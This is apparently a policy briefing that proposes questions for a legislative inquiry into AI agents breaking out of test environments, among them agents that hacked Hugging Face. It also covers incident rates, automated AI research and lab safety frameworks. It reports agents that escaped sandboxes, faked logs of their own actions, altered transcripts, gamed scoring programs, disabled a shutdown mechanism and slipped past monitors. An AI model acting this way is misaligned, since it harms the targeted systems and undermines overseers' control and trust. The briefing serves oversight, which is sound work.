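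Activity logs can supply those times if the agents could not edit them. Casar notes that the outside investigators found agents faking records of their own actions and trying to alter transcripts. An inquiry could check the logs against Hugging Face's records, from which the company counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

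A committee would need to know more than a model's name. It could know that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, for example, without knowing which filters were on or which tools and passwords the model had. It would also need to know which copy of the model was used, because a lab saves many during training. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, dating from January 2026, by an early copy of Claude Opus 4.6. Casar asked both companies whether they had used "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic had already said that its models ran without the public filters but kept their safety training.

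OpenAI connected its models with the Hugging Face breach on July 20. But its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, according to Casar, and the evaluations continued both times. A committee should request every alert from the period and ask who looked at each one and what they concluded. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* argues that, with so much of the timeline public, the useful questions are why the tests restarted on July 8, who authorised that and whether anyone passed on the observation from late May.

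Casar's follow-up letter to Anthropic asked whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unexpected network traffic before July 23, and whose job it was to read the network logs. The answer to the first question could truthfully be no whether staff had checked the logs and missed the signs or had never opened them.

"The run was monitored" can mean that the company saved a transcript, that a program scanned it later, or that a program could have stopped the run at once. Casar also asked about a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier OpenAI tests. By September 2 OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the report.

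Even a monitor that works as designed can miss an incident. In Anthropic's most serious case, the model Mythos 5 published harmful software. Anthropic replayed the case through a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A committee should ask for replays like this one, since a description of the monitor would not have revealed the weakness.

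Anthropic also tested its claim that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the three break-ins it disclosed in July. The filters blocked all three almost immediately, but probably because the test's instructions described a cyberattack. When Anthropic scored the models' actions separately, each filter still flagged more than 40% of the turns. This result supports the claim much better than what the company gave Casar in August.

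The agents' apparent aim is the hardest of the nine facts to establish. OpenAI and Hugging Face both said that the agents broke in to cheat on a test. That was true, but it left out how they were trying to cheat. According to Greenblatt, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the results. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scoring program rather than the answers, Cotra wrote in a passage quoted by Platformer. The difference matters because a lab that thinks its agents were looking for the answers might only hide the answers better. Casar notes that OpenAI's report and the outside investigators' report both describe the task instructions and scoring rules, but neither reproduces them.

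Casar's sixteenth question to Anthropic is probably the best in any of the letters. Anthropic had said on July 30 that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. The published evidence was the models' reasoning traces. Casar pointed out that Anthropic's earlier research had found such traces unreliable, and asked whether the company had any other evidence. In September Anthropic conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about the models' beliefs. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

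Reasoning traces may also become less useful. Senator Blumenthal's office cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, is "less monitorable" than earlier models. It asks how changes to the model's design will affect records of its reasoning.

The committee should ask what warnings a company had of this kind of behaviour, not just of an attack on Hugging Face. A company could reply that nobody had warned it of that attack, which would almost certainly be true because few people would have guessed the victim. But in May METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some sandbox escapes. OpenAI and Anthropic had both given METR models and private information for the report. Blumenthal also quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

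First accounts of harm can be too mild or too alarming. In September Anthropic updated its account of the database break-in to say that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. But it also said that the 15 systems that ran the harmful software probably all belonged to security companies, which deliberately install new software to inspect it. OpenAI had not told Casar what happened to the data and passwords its agents took. A company with few logs can truthfully say it has found no evidence of misuse even if misuse occurred, so investigators also need the victims' records.

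A company that says it notified those affected promptly may be counting from the day it understood what had happened. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible. Casar also complained that OpenAI's reply didn't name any government agency it had told, although GovAI says the company notified the EU authorities. A list of recipients and dates, with a copy of each notice, would establish whom OpenAI told, when, and what it said.

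"We know of no similar incidents" is the least informative answer, because it depends on how hard the company looked and what it counts as similar. Anthropic's search in September found no further cases "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

### The dispute over causes

People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about why the break-ins happened. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, called the Hugging Face breach a reason to take loss of control seriously. He argued that no human was involved in the attack, nobody had intended it, and it did real harm. Peter Wallich, formerly of AISI, saw it as a clear warning about misalignment, in which a model takes actions that its user neither intends nor wants.

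Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, disputes this account. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argues that OpenAI trained agents to hack, set them an impossible task and ran them in an insecure environment without watching them. In her view, the agents pursued the objective OpenAI had trained them to pursue, and calling them "rogue" excuses the company while advertising how powerful its models are. She also finds the message board unsurprising, because labs train agents to work together and the agents' language resembles that of hacker forums from the early 2000s.

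A third account is that the fault lay in how the test was set up. In July, after a review with Irregular, Anthropic described its three break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Irregular's test environment had an open internet connection. The set-up error behind Meta's breach also fits this account.

These accounts are more compatible than they sound. Hobbhahn's three points could all be true even if OpenAI was as careless as Khlaaf says. And a model whose training leads it to break its developer's limits in pursuit of a high score is an example of what researchers call misalignment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a framework published by GovAI, allows for this overlap. It distinguishes causes in the system itself, such as its training data, from causes in its surroundings and from errors such as misunderstanding a request. An investigator who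 finds one cause should keep looking for the others.

The disagreement is about the remedy. Khlaaf believes that basic security would have prevented the breach. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A committee can make progress on this by asking questions whose answers would differ depending on which account is right.

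| Question | Record or test | How the answer helps |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sandbox already have a route to the internet? | Network settings on the day of the run | An open route supports the set-up account; a closed one means the agent got past a control |
| Did the agent recognise that the action was off limits? | Task instructions, reasoning traces and any attempt to hide the action | Recognition points to misalignment; its absence points to a mistake |
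| Does the agent stop when someone makes the facts plain? | Reruns from the same point with one fact changed | An agent that carries on is harder to explain by a faulty set-up |
| Do other models do the same in the same environment? | The same test on several models | Large differences mean that the environment is only part of the cause |
| Did training reward this behaviour? | Practice tasks, scoring rules and a search of training runs | A reward for it would link the agents' conduct to the company's choices |
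| Which ordinary controls were missing, and who knew? | System logs, security reviews and staff messages | Known gaps support Khlaaf's charge of negligence |

The second question follows a distinction in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating the behaviour of AI models. The essay calls a bad action misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and a mistake if it didn't realise it was doing harm. It also describes ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one, models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, but stopped once researchers made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority.

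Anthropic has tried several of these tests on Mythos 5. It reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the harmful software. Stronger hints that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it carried on stayed at about 45%. When a line in the results stated outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never published the software by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The first result is hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding, but the second suggests that clear information would have prevented the worst of the harm.

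The internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, which made it seem better behaved. But it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns, so it may have stopped during the incident by chance. A committee should be wary of drawing conclusions about a model's character from a single run.

Comparisons between models also suggest that the environment alone was not to blame. In a simulated hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5, did so in 12%. None of the eight production models that Anthropic tested attacked Hugging Face in a simplified copy of the OpenAI incident. A version that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to exploit faulty tests did so in 38% of runs.

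Those percentages call for some caution because Anthropic was testing its own models, the auditing program was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were right when they concluded that they were in a simulation. The percentages are still evidence that training matters, which strengthens Khlaaf's case for demanding records of training data and rewards. Anthropic now regrets training Mythos 5 without certain practice tasks designed to teach a model to respect limits. At the time, staff had found the version without them much more usable.

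The company now attributes the incidents to both misaligned behaviour and the open connection, though it still says that proper isolation would have prevented them. On the evidence so far, this is the most convincing explanation for Anthropic's cases.

OpenAI's case is less settled. The agents got out by exploiting an unknown flaw, which an open connection can't explain. But Junade Ali, a security expert quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, said the hacking agent had indirect internet access from the start. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 also suggest that OpenAI had some monitoring but didn't act on it, which is a different failing from the one Khlaaf describes. She points out that METR's investigators saw the agents' reasoning and messages but not the system logs, which are the records most likely to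 show whether OpenAI was negligent.

METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Investigators can rerun an incident only if the company kept the transcript and a copy of the files the agent was working with. If the agent used live websites, they may have to simulate the sites' replies.

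### Counting incidents

For a committee that wants to know how common break-ins are, Anthropic's July review is a good place to start because the company published the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. There were three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2.1 per 100,000.

That figure holds only if the review found every incident. Dividing it by the detection rate, the share of real incidents that a search finds, corrects for missed cases. If the review caught only half, the expected true rate is about 4.3 per 100,000, or six incidents instead of three.

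The rate is also uncertain because it is based on only three incidents. Even with perfect detection, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000, assuming the incidents were independent. Anthropic's were not entirely independent, since the same contractor built all the tests in which they happened.

The rate changes again with the choice of what to count and which runs to include:

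| What is counted | Number | Runs or transcripts | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents found in July | 3 | 141,006 | 2.1 |
| Expected incidents if the July review caught half | 6 | 141,006 | 4.3 |
| Runs involved in the July incidents | 6 | 141,006 | 4.3 |
| Incidents known in September, among transcripts with signs of internet access | 4 | 9.2 million | 0.04 |
| Incidents known in September, among all transcripts searched | 4 | 481 million | 0.0008 |

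One of the July incidents involved four runs against the same company, so counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate. Between July and September, the number of known incidents rose from three to four, but the rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500. It fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many of them from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, not because the models had become safer. A company that wanted to look good could quote the figure in the last row without saying anything false.

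Runs also differ in length. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which gives a model far more opportunity to go wrong than a five-minute test. Incidents per thousand hours of agent activity might be a fairer way to compare labs, provided the tests were similar.

The detection rate is the hardest number to obtain. Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts that included the January break-in. The company later replayed the three original incidents through its offline monitor, which caught two. Neither result gives a reliable rate, but a lab can estimate one by hiding known examples among ordinary transcripts and counting how many its search finds.

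Without an estimate of the share of incidents each lab catches, a comparison of their reported rates can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one lab catches 90% of its incidents and reports three per 100,000 runs, while another catches 20% and reports one. The first lab's true rate is about 3.3 per 100,000 runs and the second's is 5, so the second lab has the higher rate even though it reports a third as many incidents.

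### Rewriting two weak questions

Casar's seventh question to each company asks whether it commits to guardrails that will "guarantee an incident like this does not happen again". A careless company can say yes, and a careful one would have to admit that nobody can guarantee this. A committee would learn more from a question like this:

> List every environment in which your models run with reduced safeguards, including those supplied by contractors. For each, when did someone outside the team that built it last test whether a model could reach the internet, and what did they find? Can a monitor stop a run there without waiting for a person, and how often has it done so since September 1?

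A committee could check the answers against test reports and records of stopped runs. It could also ask the same question about measures the labs have already announced. For example, Anthropic said in its August 31 post that some high-risk training environments would stay paused until staff had reviewed them. The committee could ask which of these have reopened, when, and who reviewed them first.

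The second weak question asks whether the company believes it has now identified every unauthorised action its models took. An executive can honestly say yes after a poor search. Casar did ask what would prevent a complete accounting, but a company could answer that in general terms. This version asks for the search itself:

> For each search for unauthorised actions since January 1, 2026, what period, models and types of run did you cover, how many runs were there, and how did you define an unauthorised action? How many runs did the search flag, how many did a person read, and in how many did you confirm an unauthorised action? What share of known or planted cases did the search find? Which sets of runs did it leave out, and how did you check that you have listed them all?

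Casar said Anthropic's August reply to him did not fully explain which period, models and types of test its 141,006 runs covered. The company found the missing transcripts that month only because it was assembling files for METR. If it had been required in July to account for every set of runs, it might have found the January break-in before publishing its first count.

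## Questions about how models are developed and used inside companies

An inquiry also needs to cover ordinary development, where no agent has broken into anything. American disclosure laws barely cover this work, but the labs keep records of it and have shown some of them to outsiders. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. Because the companies gave this information to a non-profit, they will find it hard to tell a committee that they can't collect it. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

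### Unreleased models

A committee should start by asking for a list of models, and it will have to define what counts as a model. A list limited to models with product names would leave out OpenAI's research prototype, which took part in the Hugging Face breach. A better list would include every copy or variant that staff or agents used for work, or that the lab tested with reduced safeguards.

News about a model's release doesn't show whether the model is in use inside the company. UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026) records a question from David Reed, an MP, about "the decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier AI model". The government's answer of December 3 neither confirmed nor denied the decision. If Anthropic had paused the release, it could still have been using the model internally.

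Outsiders judge the state of AI by the models they can test, so they may miss changes that show up only in internal ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump when Mythos arrived, but that including the internal models shows progress is clearly speeding up.

The company should report how its best internal and public models score on the same tests, with the same tools and computing power, because differences in set-up can distort the comparison. In *Import AI 468*, Clark describes a benchmark on which AI systems try to improve other models. Without added software, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 34.1% and Fable 5 scored 41.8%. With software from the start-up Intology, Opus 5 scored 44.7%.

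The gap is clearer when expressed in months as well as points. A hypothetical internal model that scores six points above the public one is six months ahead if scores rise by 12 points a year, but only three months ahead if they rise by 24. A company could therefore truthfully say that its internal lead had halved in months, even though the gap in points was unchanged and only the rate of progress had doubled.

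Outsiders mostly have to guess how long a lab uses a model before releasing it. In an analysis of how much code Anthropic's staff produce, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) could write only that the company "probably" had two particular models in the last quarter of 2025. The committee should ask for dates for each model rather than an average over released models, which would exclude those that never came out. The dates should start with the first time anyone outside the training team used the model for work.

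*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that labs keep permission lists of what an AI system may do with different levels of human approval, including none. Such a list records the access a company intended to give. OpenAI presumably never meant its agents to have full administrator access to a research cluster, but they got it in July. The committee therefore also needs logs of the passwords and other credentials the agents used.

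How a lab divides its computing power between capability and safety work would reveal a good deal about its priorities. METR planned to examine this at Anthropic in the autumn. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A committee should ask why and then request the figures on how Anthropic divides its computing power.

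It should also ask how the company defines safety work. Suppose a lab uses 50% of its computing power to serve customers, 45% to make its models more capable and 5% for safety research. Safety research then gets 10% of the computing power used for research, but only 5% of the total. Either figure rises if the lab also counts the filters that run on customers' requests. Growth figures can also mislead. Kwa writes that computing power is tripling every year. At that rate, a lab could double the computing power it uses for safety research in a year while safety research's share of the total fell by a third.

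| Matter | Model question | Unit | Period | Record to request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Which models have you used or tested without releasing them, and which are still in use? | Number of models, with dates and status | Since January 1, 2025 | Register of saved models; internal launch notices |
| Capability gap | How did your best internal and best public models score on the same tests? | Points, and months of progress | First day of each quarter since January 2025 | Full test results, with the tools and computing power used |
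| Time in internal use | When did staff outside the training team first use each model for work, and when, if ever, did the public get it? | Days | Every model first used since January 1, 2025 | Access logs; release approvals |
| Access | Which systems and credentials could agents use without a person's approval, and which did they use? | Number of agents at each permission level | Each month since January 2026 | Permission lists; credential logs |
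| Computing power | How much went to capability research, safety research, customers and internal agents? | Chip-hours, and share of the total | Each month since January 2025 | Usage records; budget decisions; definitions of each category |

### What labs have said about automated AI research

Experts disagree about how much it matters that labs use AI to develop AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on this in July 2025 and reports that some observers see evidence that full automation is coming, perhaps with a rapid acceleration of capabilities, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation by 2028.

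The labs' accounts of what AI already does are mostly examples and counts of code. In February OpenAI said, in an announcement quoted by Hyperdimensional, that its researchers had used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run of GPT-5.3-Codex. In June Anthropic said that Claude was writing the large majority of the code the company merged into its codebase (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

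In August Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. It put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed how close to two the company thought the figure was.

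METR has twice reviewed what Anthropic's risk reports say about automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A committee should ask every lab for both the private and public versions of each risk report.

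### Measuring how much of the research AI does

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated research and its effects. The most useful for an inquiry cover which tasks labs delegate to AI, how much time this saves, how well people check the results, and how fast the models improve.

The share of tasks a lab delegates to AI depends heavily on how it divides its work into tasks. If an agent writes 100 test scripts while a researcher decides which model to train next, AI has done 99% of the tasks by a simple count. IFP therefore wants labs to report how large and sophisticated the delegated tasks are. It also suggests comparing the computing power used for experiments designed by AI with that used for experiments designed by people. Chan and colleagues propose surveying staff each time a lab makes a major decision, such as launching a training run, to ask whether AI proposed the options,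 supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted without much change.

The time AI saves is hard to measure because people are poor judges of it. Kwa cites a METR study in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. In Anthropic's March staff survey, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, but this is weak evidence of the real increase.

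Randomised experiments, in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it, used to be the way to measure how much time AI saves. But METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers in its study were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, although METR was paying them $50 an hour. AI would probably have helped most with these tasks, so the experiment likely understates the time saved. Few lab employees would now be willing to work without AI for months, so a committee will probably have to rely on records of how long past projects took.

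To assess human review, Chan and colleagues suggest that labs randomly sample AI-written code, data analyses and training logs, and record what kind of review each sample received, whether it contained defects and when someone found them. The share of work that people reviewed means little on its own, because a review can be a quick glance or a detailed audit. If many defects turn up after the code is in use, the reviews aren't working, even if a person approved every change.

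The speed of progress is the rise in test scores over time, or the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score. It measures results directly but doesn't identify their cause, since better data or larger training runs would have the same effect.

IFP wants labs to publish most of these figures voluntarily and opposes a legal mandate. It would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how models should behave. It also recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside the labs, so that the government can follow automated research directly.

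Chan and colleagues prefer confidential reporting for the more sensitive figures. They would have governments collect data on AI's part in major decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, how computing power is used, and the share of research spending that goes to it. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes a bill that would let federal evaluators request some of this data. A committee can begin without choosing between these proposals, because it can demand the figures once, in confidence, without creating a permanent reporting duty.

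### From AI-written code to faster research

Suppose AI makes 80% of a lab's research work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. Both numbers are illustrative. If a project used to take 100 days, the unchanged part still takes 20 days and the rest shrinks from 80 days to eight. The project now takes 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times faster:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could go at most five times faster. The table gives the overall speed-up for other illustrative inputs. The share of work is the share of total time that the work took before AI.

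| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI does it 3 times faster | AI does it 10 times faster | AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |

How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the research time coding used to take and how much faster coding has become, not on the share of code that AI writes. Two labs could both report that AI writes 90% of their code and have very different speedups. In one, coding used to take 20% of research time and is now only 1.2 times as fast, because staff spend so long checking the AI's code. Research as a whole goes about 3% faster. In the other, coding used to take 60% of research time and is now ten times as fast, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast.

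The amount of code is more informative than the share, but it still overstates the gain. Kwa started with Anthropic's eightfold increase in code and assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding. Under a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, each researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Research also depends on computing power, which faster coding does not increase. Kwa accounted for this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt and estimated that the lab as a whole would work about 1.8 times as fast.

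Kwa's model differs from the worked example because it lets researchers change how they work when code becomes easier to produce. If they had kept the same mix of coding and other work, the amount of code could at most have doubled, so the mix must have changed for it to increase eightfold. Some of the extra code may be of little use or more verbose. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the true increase is 4.4 times, and each researcher's output rises only about 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

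To calculate how much AI has sped up research, a committee would need to know how researchers divided their time before AI, how much faster each activity has become after counting time for checking and corrections, and how long projects wait for computing power. It should also compare how long similar projects took from proposal to result. If the calculation gives a speed-up of 3.6 times but projects finish only 1.5 times faster, one of the inputs is wrong or something else is delaying the work.

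### METR's November findings

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the most detailed outside study of automated research at a lab. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. The work took 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny, it occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews.

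METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On its main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, the models improved 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low.

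METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and other factors raised it the rest of the way to 1.9. But AI was already helping with research during the earlier period, so the comparison can't show how fast Anthropic would be progressing without it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

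Outsiders can't check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR took no payment from Anthropic. It published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A committee could copy much of that table into a subpoena. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena the full report.

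A British parliamentary committee has already asked Anthropic for the redacted material. In a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf because the material could accelerate other developers. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne has the better argument, since Anthropic's reason for refusing applies to publication and not to a confidential copy.

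Progress also varies with the kind of task. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated a measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. On the original measure, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the update showed that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR had to add harder tasks because most tasks in the original measure took people eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026).

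Models are weaker at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. A committee should therefore ask for separate figures on open-ended work such as choosing experiments, which will increasingly determine how fast a lab can progress if AI speeds up everything else.

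| Matter | Model question | Unit | Period | Record to request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated tasks | In a random sample of finished research tasks, which did AI choose, design, carry out or check? | Share of tasks, weighted by the hours a person would have needed | Each quarter since January 2025 | Project records; agent logs |
| Time saved | How long did similar projects take from proposal to result, including checking and waiting for computing power? | Days per project | Since March 2024, where METR's comparison begins | Project schedules; time records; computing queues |
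| Human review | How much AI-written code and analysis did a person check before use, and how much proved defective? | Share at each level of review; defects per 1,000 changes | Each month since January 2026 | Review histories; bug reports |
| Speed of progress | How fast have your models improved, including unreleased ones, and how much of the change do you attribute to AI? | Points per month, for checkable and open-ended tasks separately | Since March 2024 | Unredacted outside assessments; private risk reports; internal estimates |

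### Training choices that affect oversight

Monitors and investigators rely on reasoning traces, and training can make these less useful without anyone intending it. If a grading program penalises suspicious reasoning, a model can learn to leave it out of the trace while behaving the same way. A model that earns points only for correct answers may drift into a shorthand that people can't follow. A new design might also do more of its reasoning in internal calculations that never appear as text.

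To test whether this has happened, the company should measure how often a monitor detects planted bad actions with and without the reasoning trace, because a committee couldn't tell from reading a few traces. The company should repeat the measurement for successive models so that any decline is visible. OpenAI presumably has such measurements already, since it has called GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than earlier models.

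The behavior that training rewards can matter as much as whether a model's reasoning stays readable. A model that often earns points may have learned the skill the task was meant to teach, or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a July study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell these apart. The researchers took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each copy that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Copies from later in the run sided more with the grader.

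The run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how strongly a released model seeks reward. But a committee could ask for the same test on newer models, if the lab has kept copies of them from several stages of training.

On December 3, researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), a mathematical framework for why traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. The intuition is that pleasing the grader earns points on almost every practice task, while a trick suited to one task earns points only there. If the prediction holds for real training runs, a lab can't cite the variety of its practice tasks as evidence that its models have learned the right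 lessons.

A committee should also ask what a lab does with a model after discovering that training has rewarded the wrong behaviour. According to Clark, Mowshowitz believes that OpenAI took the models that had used the agents' message board and continued training them from where they had left off. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has no inside knowledge of OpenAI and urged it to disclose what it did. Nolan reports that OpenAI, in its disclosure about the Hugging Face incident, said it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype. This leaves open whether other models came from the same copy or learned from its transcripts.

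Models can also influence their successors by writing practice tasks, grading answers or designing tests. A fault in one model could then pass to the next, and a person who reads only a summary of the work might not notice. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a proposal by international scientists that no AI system should improve itself or another system without explicit human approval and assistance. It adds that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

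A committee can find out what approval means in practice by picking a few recent training changes at random. For each, it should ask which parts an AI model wrote, who approved them, what that person read and how long the review took. If the lab relies on tests that AI designed, the committee should also ask who checked that the tests were useful.

| Matter | Model question | Unit | Period | Record to request |
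|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Did any score in training depend on the reasoning trace, and how well do monitors work with and without it? | Share of planted bad actions caught | Every frontier model trained since January 1, 2025 | Scoring rules; monitor test results |
| Rewarded behaviour | Which practice tasks rewarded behaviour you did not intend, and did you keep the training that used them? | Share of practice tasks; days of training kept and discarded | Since January 1, 2025 | Reviews of practice tasks; grading programs; copies from several stages of training |
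| Training after an incident | From which copy did training resume, and did any model learn from the incident's transcripts? | Number of models and transcripts | Since May 12, 2026, for OpenAI; from the first known incident elsewhere | Records of which model came from which; training data inventories |
| Influence on successors | Which practice tasks, grading programs and tests did an earlier model write, and who approved them? | Share written by AI; minutes of human review | Every frontier model trained since January 1, 2026 | Code histories; approval records |

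## Questions about safety commitments and who made the decisions

A committee can learn what a lab did from its logs and training records. To judge whether the lab should have acted differently, the committee can start with the lab's own safety framework, which California law now requires large developers to publish and follow. It also needs to know who had the authority to decide, what they knew at the time and whether anyone objected.

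### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a lab promises to put certain safeguards in place if a model becomes able to do a certain dangerous thing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

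OpenAI first runs automated tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed it. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that can ask for deeper testing by experts. If the group decides that the model has crossed the threshold, it also reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could still occur and how well each protection works. The group then recommends deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards.

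Developers still have to use judgement when interpreting the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI considered such results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, but it treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

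The framework has no general procedure for granting exceptions, and OpenAI's leaders have little need for one because the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, appoints the advisory group's members and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but neither has to approve them first. An exception could therefore look like any other approval in the company's records. An inquiry should ask for every case in which OpenAI's leaders rejected the advisory group's recommendation or acted before receiving one.

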